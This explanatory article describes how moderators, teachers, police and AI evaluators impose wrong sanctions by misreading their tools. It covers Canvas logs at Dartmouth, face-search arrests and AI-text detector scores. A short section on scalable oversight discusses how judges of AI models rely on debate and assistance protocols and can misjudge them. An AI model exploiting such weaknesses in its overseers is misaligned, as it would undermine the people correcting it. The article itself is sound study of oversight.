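# Sanction errors caused by overseers misunderstanding their own tools

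## What a sanction error is, and when misunderstanding the tool is its cause

A sanction error is a punishment for conduct that did not warrant it, such as a ban for a harmless post or a failing grade for an honest essay. Some of these errors happen because the person judging misunderstands the software she uses. Suppose a moderator on a discussion site sees "reported 12 times" beside a user's name, takes it to mean that 12 people complained, and bans him. But the counter includes repeat reports, and two people who dislike him sent all 12.

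The counter worked as its makers intended, and the moderator followed her site's policy on widely reported users, but she misunderstood the number the counter showed. The same kind of mistake can occur wherever people in authority see conduct mainly through software. The overseer is the person with authority to judge conduct and impose a consequence, such as a moderator, a teacher, a police officer, or someone who evaluates AI systems. The tool is the software through which the overseer sees conduct or acts on it. The sanction is the consequence for supposed misconduct. It may be a ban or an arrest for a person, or a training penalty or a blocked action for an AI model.

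### From conduct to sanction

Between what someone does and what happens to them lie several links, and a wrong sanction can start at any of them.

| Link | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Someone acts | Nobody broke a rule, or somebody else did |
| Record | Software or staff store a trace of the act | The trace is missing, out of date or under the wrong name |
| Output | The tool turns records into a count, score, match or alert | A fault produces a false output |
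| Reading | The overseer forms a belief about what the output means | She takes it to mean something else |
| Decision | She sets that belief against the rules | She skips a check or applies the wrong rule |
| Action | She gives the tool a command | The command reaches people or posts she did not intend |
| Correction | Someone appeals or reviews the case | No review takes place, or the reviewer repeats the mistake |

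The middle of the chain resembles the model of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In this model, monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. An overseer can therefore see all the information she needs and still misinterpret it.

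When police use cameras that read license plates, the error can be in the police record or in the camera's output. The cameras compare passing plates with a "hotlist" of wanted ones and alert officers to a match. In August 2026 officers near Milwaukee drew their guns on a driver whose plate the camera had read correctly. As Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake* reports, police staff had failed to delete an alert that was days out of date. The error was in the record, so an officer who understood plate readers perfectly could still have made the stop. In Española, New Mexico, according to a lawsuit that CBS News describes, a camera misread the final "2" of a plate as a "7", and police handcuffed the driver's 12-year-old sister.

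### Telling a misreading from other causes

A misreading is a false belief about what the tool records, what its output means, what state it is in or what a command does. The moderator's belief about the counter is an example. With slightly different facts, her error would have a different cause. If a bug had made the counter show 12 after a single report, the cause would be a malfunction, a failure of the tool to do what its makers designed it to do. If the tool had labeled a harmless post "probable harassment" and she had banned its author without opening the post, the cause would be over-reliance, which means following a tool's output when it is wrong, whether or not one understands the tool. And if she had known that only two people sent the reports, and thought two determined complainants were enough for a ban, she and her critics would agree on what the counter meant but disagree about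 the rules.

Over-reliance and misreading can overlap, but they call for different remedies. In the original story, the counter correctly showed that 12 reports had arrived, but the moderator needed to know what that number measured. A more accurate counter would not have protected the user, and a general warning to distrust software might not have either, because she had no reason to doubt the number.

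A misreading caused a sanction error if the same overseer, given the same output and a correct understanding of the tool, would not have imposed the sanction. "Correct understanding" must mean knowing how the tool is designed to work. If it also included knowing about undiscovered faults, every malfunction would count as a misreading, since no overseer would act on output from a tool she knew was broken. The test doesn't settle who is to blame, because the overseer may have ignored the manual, or there may have been no manual that would have helped.

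A May 2023 case at a Texas university is an example of a sanction error caused by misunderstanding a tool. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, an animal science instructor pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He gave zeros to the essays it flagged and told the class that everyone would receive an "X", meaning incomplete. ChatGPT cannot answer that question. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that its replies are not reliable evidence of authorship, and another OpenAI page, for educators, calls them "random". The messages the Post quoted mention no other evidence, so an instructor who knew this would have had no grounds for the penalties.

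The consequences were milder than some early news reports said. Texas A&M University-Commerce stated that no student failed the class or missed graduation because of the matter, that the X was temporary, and that several students had cleared their names. But its spokesman told the Post that students who chose to write a new assignment wouldn't receive their diplomas until they finished it. One student admitted to using ChatGPT. The instructor had misunderstood the tool in that case too, but if the student's use of ChatGPT broke the course's rules, the sanction was for real misconduct and there was no sanction error.

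Some speeding penalties in England fail the test. In December 2025, the government minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* that on some roads with variable limits there was occasionally a slight delay between the cameras and the signs. Some drivers had too little time to react to a new limit, and the cameras recorded others as speeding when the limit had already changed. This had happened about 2,650 times since 2021, and the roads agency reported the fault only after someone challenged a speeding offence on the M5 motorway. A malfunction caused these penalties, and police officers who fully understood the cameras' design would have issued them too.

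The detention of a car reviewer and his wife in Plymouth, Minnesota, in June 2026 is a mixed case. He was driving a Range Rover test vehicle, and cameras made by Flock had alerted officers to its plate on two days that week, according to the police statement in FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that keeps a list of such incidents, attributes the case to a misread plate. But these systems may also alert officers to partial matches by design. Schneier, in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes an explanation that police want these alerts because they sometimes have only part of a plate at first. Officers are then supposed to compare the plates themselves and notice that they want 34 DTM while the car in front of them has 34 10 DTM.

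If the alert in Plymouth was of this sort, the tool did what its users had asked of it. An officer who took the alert to mean "this is the wanted plate" misread it, and for that officer, misunderstanding the tool caused the error. An officer who knew that the match might be partial but made the stop without comparing the plates relied on the tool too much, and understanding it correctly did not prevent the error. According to a report described in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, Los Angeles police officers often do not try to verify an alert before a stop, although policy requires them to. The published accounts of the Plymouth stop do not establish which mistake the officers made, and different officers may have made different ones.

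### When the overseer judges an AI model

People who supervise AI systems depend on tools even more heavily, because they often cannot check the work directly. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem these methods address. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Supervision here means labels, reward signals or critiques, so a judge's mistake can affect what the model learns. Most proposals give the judge some assistance. In debate, for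 example, one or two AI systems argue both sides of a question, and a human judge, in the words of Bowman and colleagues, "is then expected to use these arguments to choose an answer".

The field usually assumes that the judge can use the help. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes most protocols as ways to help a judge identify errors, which presupposes a judge who can follow the help to the error. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) state the assumption more strictly in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, writing that current protocols assume a single human can give a clear and correct judgement on each small piece of a task. They doubt this for research questions on which experts disagree. A judge who misunderstands the tool would break the same assumption even on an easy question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) relaxes it by treating the human as a verifier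 who may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees include an explicit limit on how often that happens, and users have to supply the figure for each application. Experiments have compared judges with and without assistance, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

### Mental models and Norman's two gulfs

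A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, distinguishes the designer's model of a system from the user's model, and both from the system image, which consists of the displays, labels, manuals and error messages that the user encounters. The user never sees the designer's model and builds her own from the system image. Since people do not always read documentation, most of what they need to know has to be on the screen. The designers of the moderator's counter knew that it added up repeat reports, but the moderator saw only a three-word label.

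Norman writes that mental models are "neither complete nor accurate", but people act on them anyway. In an earlier chapter in the collection *Mental Models* (1983), he observed that people forget the details of systems they have not used for a while and confuse similar devices. A moderator who had come from a site where the counter did count people could easily assume that the new site's counter did too.

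Norman's own refrigerator shows that a clear label can mislead. It had two controls, labeled "freezer" and "fresh food", but he found that each affected both compartments. He suspected that the refrigerator had only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat. Each change took 24 hours to settle, so it was hard to learn how the controls worked by trying them.

Norman calls the distance between a system's state and what the user can tell of it the gulf of evaluation. To cross it, she has to perceive the display, interpret it and compare the result with her goal. The gulf of execution is the distance between what she wants and the commands that would bring it about. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) argue that a display bridges the gulf of evaluation when it presents a good model of the system in a form that is easy to perceive and interpret. They add that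 the distance always depends on the user's task as well as the interface. For example, "Reported 12 times" would serve an engineer who wants to know how heavily people use the report button, but it serves a moderator badly if she wants to know how many people objected.

Overseers can make mistakes at both gulfs. In evaluation, an overseer may misunderstand what a record or match proves, for example by treating a login as proof of who sat at the keyboard. She may also misunderstand what a number means, as the moderator did, or be wrong about the tool's state, such as whether an alert is still live. In execution, she may misjudge what a rule will do and write a filter that removes posts she didn't intend it to catch.

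### Three rates that overseers confuse

Numbers from detection tools are especially easy to misunderstand because several different percentages can describe the same tool. Suppose 10,000 students each hand in an essay, 200 of them cheat, and a detector flags 650 of the essays.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Innocent | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

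The base rate is the share of all cases that are real violations, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the tool flags, here 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, here 160 out of 650, or about 25%. About three in four flagged students in this example are innocent, but a teacher who hears "5% false positives" may conclude that a flagged student is 95% likely to have cheated. Bayes' rule, which connects these rates, gives an even lower positive predictive value for the same detector in a class where a smaller share of students cheat.

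The error rate for the English speed cameras could easily be mistaken for a false positive rate. Over the years in question, the affected cameras activated about 6 million times, and 2,650 of those activations, or roughly 0.04%, were wrong. This is a share of the drivers the cameras flagged, so it bears on positive predictive value, and it counts only the errors from this one fault. Calculating a false positive rate would require a count of everyone who drove past within the limit.

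## Taking an activity log or a face match as proof of what someone did

An accurate access log shows that a device requested a page from a server, but a disciplinary committee wants to know whether a student read the page. A tablet lying idle in a bag can send the same request. Face search has a similar limit. It finds the people in a database who look most like the person in a photograph, and it can return candidates even when that person isn't in the database.

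### What a Canvas log records

Canvas is a website where universities post course material and collect homework. When a student opens a page, her browser requests it from Canvas's server, which logs the request. According to the user guide from Instructure, the company that owns Canvas, administrators can then see the page's address, the date, the type of browser and an "interaction time". A file they can download adds the IP address, which identifies the internet connection. Interaction time estimates how long the student was clicking or typing. It is only a rough guide to how long she spent reading, since people can read a page without touching anything.

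A device can send the request without anyone using it. Canvas, like many websites, uses a technique called AJAX, which lets an open page contact the server by itself to fetch updates. If a student revises on her tablet on Monday night and leaves the pages open, the tablet may still be sending requests under her name during Tuesday's exam. This can happen even while the device is asleep, according to *Dartmouth drops cheating charges against med students, apologizes for flawed investigation*, from FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group). A software engineer at the New York Times read Canvas's code and found several ways it could create activity data with nobody using the device, as his colleague recounted in NHPR's *Amid Cheating Allegations, Many Dartmouth Medical Students Deny Charges*. In a comment under Instructure's *Page Views Changes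 to Improve Accessibility and Data Management*, a user counted 98 pages of entries in one student's log for little more than a day, and remarked that the mobile apps generate a lot of activity.

Some patterns help to separate automatic requests from deliberate ones.

| | Points toward an automatic request | Points toward a deliberate one |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Regular intervals, or several files at the same moment | Uneven gaps, long enough to read each page |
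| Subject | Pages unrelated to the exam | Pages that would help with the question on the screen |
| Exam activity | A request in the same second that the student enters an answer on another device | A request during a pause, then a new or changed answer |
| Other days | The same requests when there is no exam | Requests only during exams |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found several of the signs of automatic requests when it examined logs from Dartmouth's medical school. EFF (2021) describes bursts of requests, some in the same second that a student was entering something into the exam, and many for files irrelevant to the test. The sign of regular intervals comes from FIRE's *Citing appalling due process failures at root of cheating scandal*, and the rest of the table follows from the same reasoning. None of these signs is decisive. A request for a relevant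 page is weaker evidence than it seems, because students revise shortly before an exam, so the pages still open on an idle tablet are likely to be about the right subject.

### The Dartmouth medical school case

In January 2021 a faculty member at Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine reported possible cheating in a remote, closed-book exam. Students took these exams on a device running ExamSoft, which blocks access to study materials. But the school also required them to keep a second device nearby as a backup, and administrators worried that some were using it to read Canvas, the school's course website.

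The student conduct committee at Dartmouth's medical school asked technology staff to review the Canvas logs for 18 exams that all first- and second-year students had taken that academic year. That meant more than 3,000 individual exams, according to The New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021). The students had not known that the school would use Canvas to track them. At a meeting with students, administrators said that a single confirmed incident of misconduct had prompted the search, EFF reports.

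A confirmed incident was a good reason to investigate the student involved, and perhaps to check for others, but it was weak evidence of how many others there were. A search through thousands of mostly honest exams will also turn up coincidences. If background requests resembled cheating in one honest exam in 100, about 30 of 3,000 honest exams would look suspicious.

The staff knew that Canvas generates some activity by itself, and they thought they had allowed for it. They searched for activity on a course's home page during an exam, followed by activity on a study page related to the test question, such as a practice quiz. Sean McNamara, Dartmouth's senior director of information security, told the Times that this was the pattern of "a human reading the content and selecting where they're going". The school said that a legal consulting firm had validated the analysis. The search produced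 38 potential cases. The committee soon eliminated some because a professor had told students to use Canvas, and in mid-March it charged 17 students.

Each of the 17 received an email with a spreadsheet listing the exam, the question number, the times and the names of the Canvas pages. According to documents the Times reviewed, the committee did not provide the wording of the questions, the complete logs or the time spent on each page. It also did not say whether Canvas had marked the activity as automatic or started by the user, which was the point in dispute. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at EFF, compared this to accusing someone of stealing fruit based on a snapshot of her touching an orange, without the video of what she did next.

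Students said they had less than 48 hours to respond. Most had under two minutes to make their case at the hearing, and committee members asked no follow-up questions, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating investigation embroils Geisel in controversy*. Several said the student affairs office had advised them to plead guilty although they denied cheating. The dean, Duane Compton, disputed much of this, telling the Times that the accused had received all the data behind the charges and that the office had not advised anyone who claimed innocence to plead guilty.

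The committee dismissed seven of the 17 cases. At least two of those students had argued that the audit misclassified automatic activity as cheating, and in at least one case administrators agreed, writing that "automated Canvas processes are likely to have created the data". Another student, who spoke to The Dartmouth, won dismissal with a cybersecurity expert's analysis, which found that a person could not have produced the pattern of activity. Compton argued that these dismissals showed the process was careful. They also showed that the filter for automatic activity had missed some of it, and the committee had used the same filter on everyone else.

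In April the committee sanctioned the other ten. It expelled three, and penalties for the rest included suspension, failed courses and having to repeat a year, which the Times priced at nearly $70,000. According to The Dartmouth, the severity depended on how many questions and exams had Canvas activity. A student whose idle tablet sent requests throughout the year could therefore look like a repeat cheater.

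Nine of the ten had pleaded guilty. One of them, first-year student Sirey Zhang, was accused of cheating on one question in each of three exams. He told the Times that he had not cheated, but felt he had little choice but to plead guilty after the student affairs office suggested that remorse would help him. If so, his plea did not corroborate the log, because he made it in response to the log. In another case, a professor told the committee that the Canvas pages it cited contained nothing related to the questions at issue.

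In June 2021 Compton dismissed all the charges and apologized to the students. In an email quoted in NHPR's *Dartmouth Drops Cheating Charges Against Medical Students* (2021), he wrote that the decision was "based on new information received from our learning management system provider". The students' transcripts would not mention the proceedings, according to KION's *Dartmouth medical school drops cheating sanctions against students*. EFF noted that charges had been dropped quickly for students with access to technical experts, while the others waited.

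The school never published the new information, so the number of sanction errors among the ten is unknown, and some of the students may have cheated. The reversal shows that the school had punished people on evidence it later considered too weak. The committee mistakenly believed that only a person could produce a certain sequence of page names, and that a few lines from the log were enough to see that sequence. This was a subtler mistake than not knowing about background requests.

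Instructure's documentation had already warned that the logs were suitable for "analysis in the aggregate" but not for high-stakes decisions about single users. But FIRE found one of the company's warnings deep in an instructor guide and another in a message board reply, where few administrators would see them. Blackboard, a competing platform, told EFF that it does not recommend using such data alone to detect misconduct.

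Instructure's current guide is blunter. Its page on looking up a student's activity includes the sentence "Page view data should not be used to assess academic integrity", and adds that entries can go missing or appear twice. The practice seems to have continued. In 2025 a college user wrote on the company's forum, in *Problems with GraphQL in User Pageviews reports*, that "most colleges and universities" use the reports as evidence of potential cheating, though that is one person's impression. The user was complaining that Canvas was handling more actions through a newer channel that left no details in the report, so a log could now omit things that students did.

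### What could have justified a charge

FIRE argues that the full logs should have shown whether a background process or a cheating student caused the activity, but EFF writes that it can be impossible to tell from logs alone. Either way, the committee could have looked beyond the few lines it relied on.

The committee could first have checked what the same device did on evenings without an exam. If the tablet requested the neurology pages every 20 minutes all week, the requests during the exam were not evidence of cheating. The committee could then have looked at interaction time and at which requests Canvas marked as automatic, and asked the professor whether the page contained the answer. The exam software might also have helped, if it recorded when each student changed an answer. Suppose a student left a question blank, her tablet registered clicks on a page that explained it, and a minute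 later she entered the right answer. The record would still show only that her account was used, not that she was the one using it, but she would have something specific to explain. Several such episodes from one student, with no similar activity outside exams, would have been a reasonable basis for a charge. Given Instructure's warnings, the committee would still have wanted some evidence from outside Canvas before expelling anyone.

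For later exams, Dartmouth told students to log out of Canvas on all devices beforehand. That removes most of the innocent explanations, so a Canvas request during an exam would be far more suspicious.

### How a face search produces candidates

Police run a face search when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. The software converts the face in the picture into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every face in a database, and scores each face for similarity. An examiner then looks through the highest-scoring faces and picks the best match, if any seems good enough.

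A face recognition search can show the examiner either the top candidates, up to a set number, or only those scoring above a threshold. Slides by Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrate both methods with a search whose eight best candidates score from 3.142 down to 0.016. With the first method, the examiner reviews up to eight candidates, however low their scores. With the second, a threshold of 3.0 would leave only one. NIST calls the first kind of search "investigation". It has no threshold, and according to Biometric Update, "all searches return a candidate", so some face will rank first even if the culprit is not in the database.

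A threshold helps, but less than one might expect, because each search involves so many comparisons. Suppose the database holds one million faces, and the software wrongly matches two different people in one of every 100,000 comparisons. Then the expected number of false candidates is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

If face-matching software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, searching a database of one million people will produce about ten false matches on average. If the culprit isn't in the database, every match is the wrong person. If he is there and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates. Even with such a low error rate per comparison, a search for an absent person will almost certainly return someone. The chance that it correctly returns nobody is about one in 22,000, or (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, if the comparisons are independent.

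For this reason NIST also measures errors per search. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* reports that some NIST tests set the threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people who aren't in the database return anyone above it. By the same arithmetic, reaching that rate with a million faces would require about three errors per billion comparisons. A bigger database also makes the wrong candidates more convincing. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that scores tend to rise with database size because a larger collection contains more people who look alike.

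### The arrest of Trevis Williams

In February 2025 a woman told New York police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building. She described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall who seemed to weigh about 160 pounds. In April the police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. His phone had been about 12 miles away at the time of the crime (The New York Times, 2025).

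Police linked Williams to the crime through a still from surveillance video. The department's Facial Identification Section searched for the face first and found no match. A few hours later, the detective recorded that this section had found a possible match, but other police records show that the match came from a different unit, in the Intelligence Division. This account comes from *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter in which Williams's public defenders at the Legal Aid Society ask the city to investigate. The defenders do not know whether the second unit searched other photographs or altered the picture. Williams's photograph was on file because of an arrest a week before the crime, in a case that was later dismissed.

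The face-match report that named Williams included a warning that he was only a "possible match" and that the result alone was "not probable cause to arrest". Probable cause is the legal standard for an arrest in the United States. Before arresting him, the police showed the victim six photographs, including his, all of Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. She chose Williams, and a detective wrote "Confident it is him". The victim had said the culprit was an Amazon worker who delivered near the building, but the police never asked Amazon who he was. Williams spent more than two days in jail, and the case against him was dismissed in July.

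The department's spokesman, Brad Weekes, said that the police had probable cause only once the victim identified Williams. On that view, the detectives heeded the warning by finding a second piece of evidence, but the victim's identification depended on the face match.

### Why the witness did not confirm the match

A photo lineup is useful when the police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his looks, such as a fingerprint or a stolen card. If he is innocent, there is no particular reason for him to look more like the culprit than the other men in the lineup do, so a witness who picks him adds new evidence. A face search removes this safeguard, because the software searches a huge number of people for those who look most like the culprit. An innocent man who ranks first is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, and an honest witness with a good memory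 may well choose him.

As an invented example, suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time, and the detective thinks guilt and innocence equally likely before the lineup. If an innocent suspect is no more likely to be picked than anyone else in a six-person lineup, the witness picks him at most one time in six, or about 17%. An identification then raises the probability of guilt from 50% to about 83%, which is 80 / (80 + 17). If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, the same identification raises it only to about 57%, or 80 / (80 + 60). The witness is equally confident in both cases, so her confidence doesn't help the detective tell them apart.

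Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a face search had tainted a lineup in this way. In other cases the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of the two photographs, which has the same weakness because the officer is checking for a resemblance that the software has already selected for.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

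Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, made a different mistake: they misunderstood which picture the software had searched for. They were investigating a woman who had used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in April and May 2025. Police in neighboring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran photographs from fake IDs through their own face-recognition software. The search led them to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, and they passed the result on to Fargo.

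Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted that detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He pointed out that the photograph on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it. Even a perfect match would therefore only have established whose face was on the card, and better software would not have corrected the detectives' mistaken assumption about the surveillance pictures.

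US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) reports that she says she has never been on an airplane, let alone to North Dakota. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to Fargo. She left custody on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that by then she had lost her home, car and dog.

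West Fargo's detectives, who knew what they had searched for, charged nobody over the incident in their own city, saying they lacked the evidence. This suggests that understanding the search correctly could have prevented the arrest, although the two departments were investigating separate incidents. Lipps is now suing Fargo and one of its detectives for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that the detective knew she did not match the description of the woman on the video, and that he failed to disclose where the photograph came from or that such matches are only leads. If he knew these things, misunderstanding the search was only part of the cause. The complaint also alleges that the department had no policy or training on face recognition at the time. Zibolski announced training in "understanding facial recognition returns and submissions" and banned the use of other departments' face searches.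 His interim successor, Travis Stefonowicz, told A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete" and that the department had since adopted a formal policy.

Details about a search are easily lost when its result passes from one person to another. In an earlier case that Yu and Wessler describe, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied that the suspect was Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face-recognition software had identified her, but didn't explain who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties were told only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail for the crimes.

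### The case for using matches as leads

Police departments defend face search as a way to find suspects they would otherwise never identify. They are partly right, because narrowing a million people to eleven helps enormously if detectives then check the eleven properly. New York's police have used the technology since 2011. In a statement quoted by Atlanta Black Star (2025), they credit it with success in thousands of cases, including rapes and murders, and say they "cannot and will never" arrest someone solely on a face match.

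The best algorithms are very accurate on good photographs. In 2023 NIST found that the leading ones returned the correct person in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots. In April 2025 Biometric Update reported that the best algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, had an error rate of 0.07% on a mugshot database of that size. But an algorithm can only return the correct person if that person is in the database, so the 99.9% figure does not measure how often a search for an absent person points to someone innocent. Michael King, an expert who has advised federal law enforcement, also told the Times that accuracy "may drop significantly" with the poor images common in real investigations. In an earlier round of tests, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match, which left the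 decision to human judgment.

Nobody knows how often police face searches lead to the wrong person. Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police wrongfully arrested after a false match. That is few compared with the thousands of searches New York police alone run each year, but the list includes only cases that became public. The New York department keeps no tally of its successes and failures, so nobody can calculate what share of its matches are correct.

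Ordinary checks, such as a call to Amazon or a look at bank records, would have cleared these suspects. Detroit and Indiana now require police to have some evidence of this kind, such as fingerprints or phone data, before putting a face match in a lineup, but New York has no such rule.

A judge who signs an arrest warrant depends on the detective's account of how the suspect was identified. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio to proceed. Police had arrested Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face match. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that the detective would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained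 how he arrived at Osorio's name. The detective denies wrongdoing.

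## Reading a detector's percentage as the probability of guilt

An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A teacher who runs an essay through one gets a percentage and perhaps some highlighted sentences that look like ordinary prose. She has little to check the result against, whereas a detective with a face match can compare the two photographs. The probability that the student cheated also depends on how many students use AI and on what the rules allow, so no detector can work it out from the essay alone. A teacher who sees 98% may still conclude that the student is 98% likely to have cheated.

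### Four meanings of "98%"

| Quantity | What "98%" would mean |
|---|---|
| Share of text flagged | The detector attributes 98% of this essay's text to AI |
| Model confidence | The detector's internal score for "AI" is 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Detection rate | The detector flags 98 of every 100 AI-written essays |
| Probability for this essay | Of 100 essays with this result, AI wrote 98 |

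Schnell (2026) writes in *Who Wrote This?* that most readers will assume the number is the probability that a language model wrote the essay. The percentage from Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, is instead the share of qualifying text that probably came from a language model, according to the company's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* "Qualifying" text means ordinary prose in paragraphs, so poems, code and bullet points don't count.

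A detector's percentage can be the share of a text's passages that it classifies as AI-generated, based on a confidence score for each passage. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened papers with a commercial detector called Pangram. According to NeurIPS (2026), Pangram cuts a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text. The final score is the percentage of windows with a probability above 0.75. A paper whose windows all came out at 0.76 would therefore score 100%, while a paper with half its windows at 0.99 and half at 0.70 would score 50%.

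The score also depends on the size of the windows. The NeurIPS organizers ran ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, at their request, through Pangram with three window sizes. The average score was 100% with the usual windows, 91% with windows of about 100 words and 61.8% with windows of about 50.

Other detectors report confidence in a verdict on the whole document. GPTZero, for example, estimates the probabilities that a text is "AI written", "human" or "mixed" and picks the most likely label (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026). A highly confident verdict can be wrong. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. One possible reason is that many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model,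 and text from a model's own training data is unusually predictable to it (NPR, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026).

A detection rate is the percentage of AI-written essays that a detector flags. It doesn't measure how often the detector wrongly flags human-written essays, so a program that flagged every essay, including all the human-written ones, would have a detection rate of 100%.

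To get the probability for one essay, let *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) be the chance that an AI would produce the text *x*, *P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) the chance that a human would, and *b* the base rate of AI-written essays. Bayes' rule gives

P(AI | *x*) = *b* *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) / [*b* *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) + (1 − *b*) *P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)].

The probability of guilt equals 100% only if no human could have written the text, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" about ordinary prose. He also gives the lowest average error any detector could achieve when half of all essays are AI-written, which is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if humans and AI produce every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector would misjudge 5% of essays. Longer texts can lower this error because they may contain more evidence.

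### How universities explained Turnitin's score

The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* describes the score to staff as the "percentage of text predicted to be AI-generated", which matches Turnitin's definition. The University of Wisconsin-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection* instead tells instructors that a higher score means the submission is more likely to be AI-generated, and that the score is an average of the scores for its segments.

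The average of an essay's likelihood scores can equal the share of its text that is flagged, or be very different. Suppose a detector scores ten equal segments of an essay and flags only those above 0.5. If four segments score 1 and the rest score 0, the average and the share flagged are both 40%. If all ten score 0.4, the average is still 40%, but the detector flags nothing.

The two explanations also lead a teacher to different conclusions. A student who pastes one obvious chatbot paragraph into a long essay might get a score of 25%. An instructor who reads that score as the probability of cheating would think the student is probably innocent, although the paragraph may be almost certainly AI-written. Another student might score 100% because the detector flags her whole essay as slightly suspicious. UW-Superior does warn that a high score is inconclusive and advises instructors to talk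 to the student first.

Australian Catholic University's staff page *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* correctly defined the score as the proportion of the work that the tool is confident AI wrote, but added a second percentage, "with 98 per cent confidence". The phrase probably came from Turnitin's early publicity. A University of Southern California help page reproduces wording from when the detector was trained on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. According to that wording, if Turnitin reports that AI generated 40% of a text, "we're 98% confident that is the case".

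Neither page makes clear what the 98% measures. It could apply to each highlighted sentence, to the whole document or to the 40% estimate, in which case it would need a margin of error. If it meant that 98% of flagged essays contain AI text, the figure would have to vary from class to class.

### The same detection rate in two classes

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 95% of the AI-written ones. The table compares a class with rare AI use and many false accusations to one with common AI use and few false accusations. Schnell uses the rare-use example.

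| | AI use rare | AI use common |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of AI-written essays | 1% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| AI-written essays, and how many the detector flags | 100, of which 95 | 3,000, of which 2,850 |
| Human-written essays, and how many the detector flags | 9,900, of which 495 | 7,000, of which 70 |
| All flagged essays | 590 | 2,920 |
| Share of flagged essays that AI wrote | 16% | 98% |

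Either change alone would have helped. With a base rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 5%, AI would have written 89% of the flagged essays. With a base rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 1%, the figure would be 49%.

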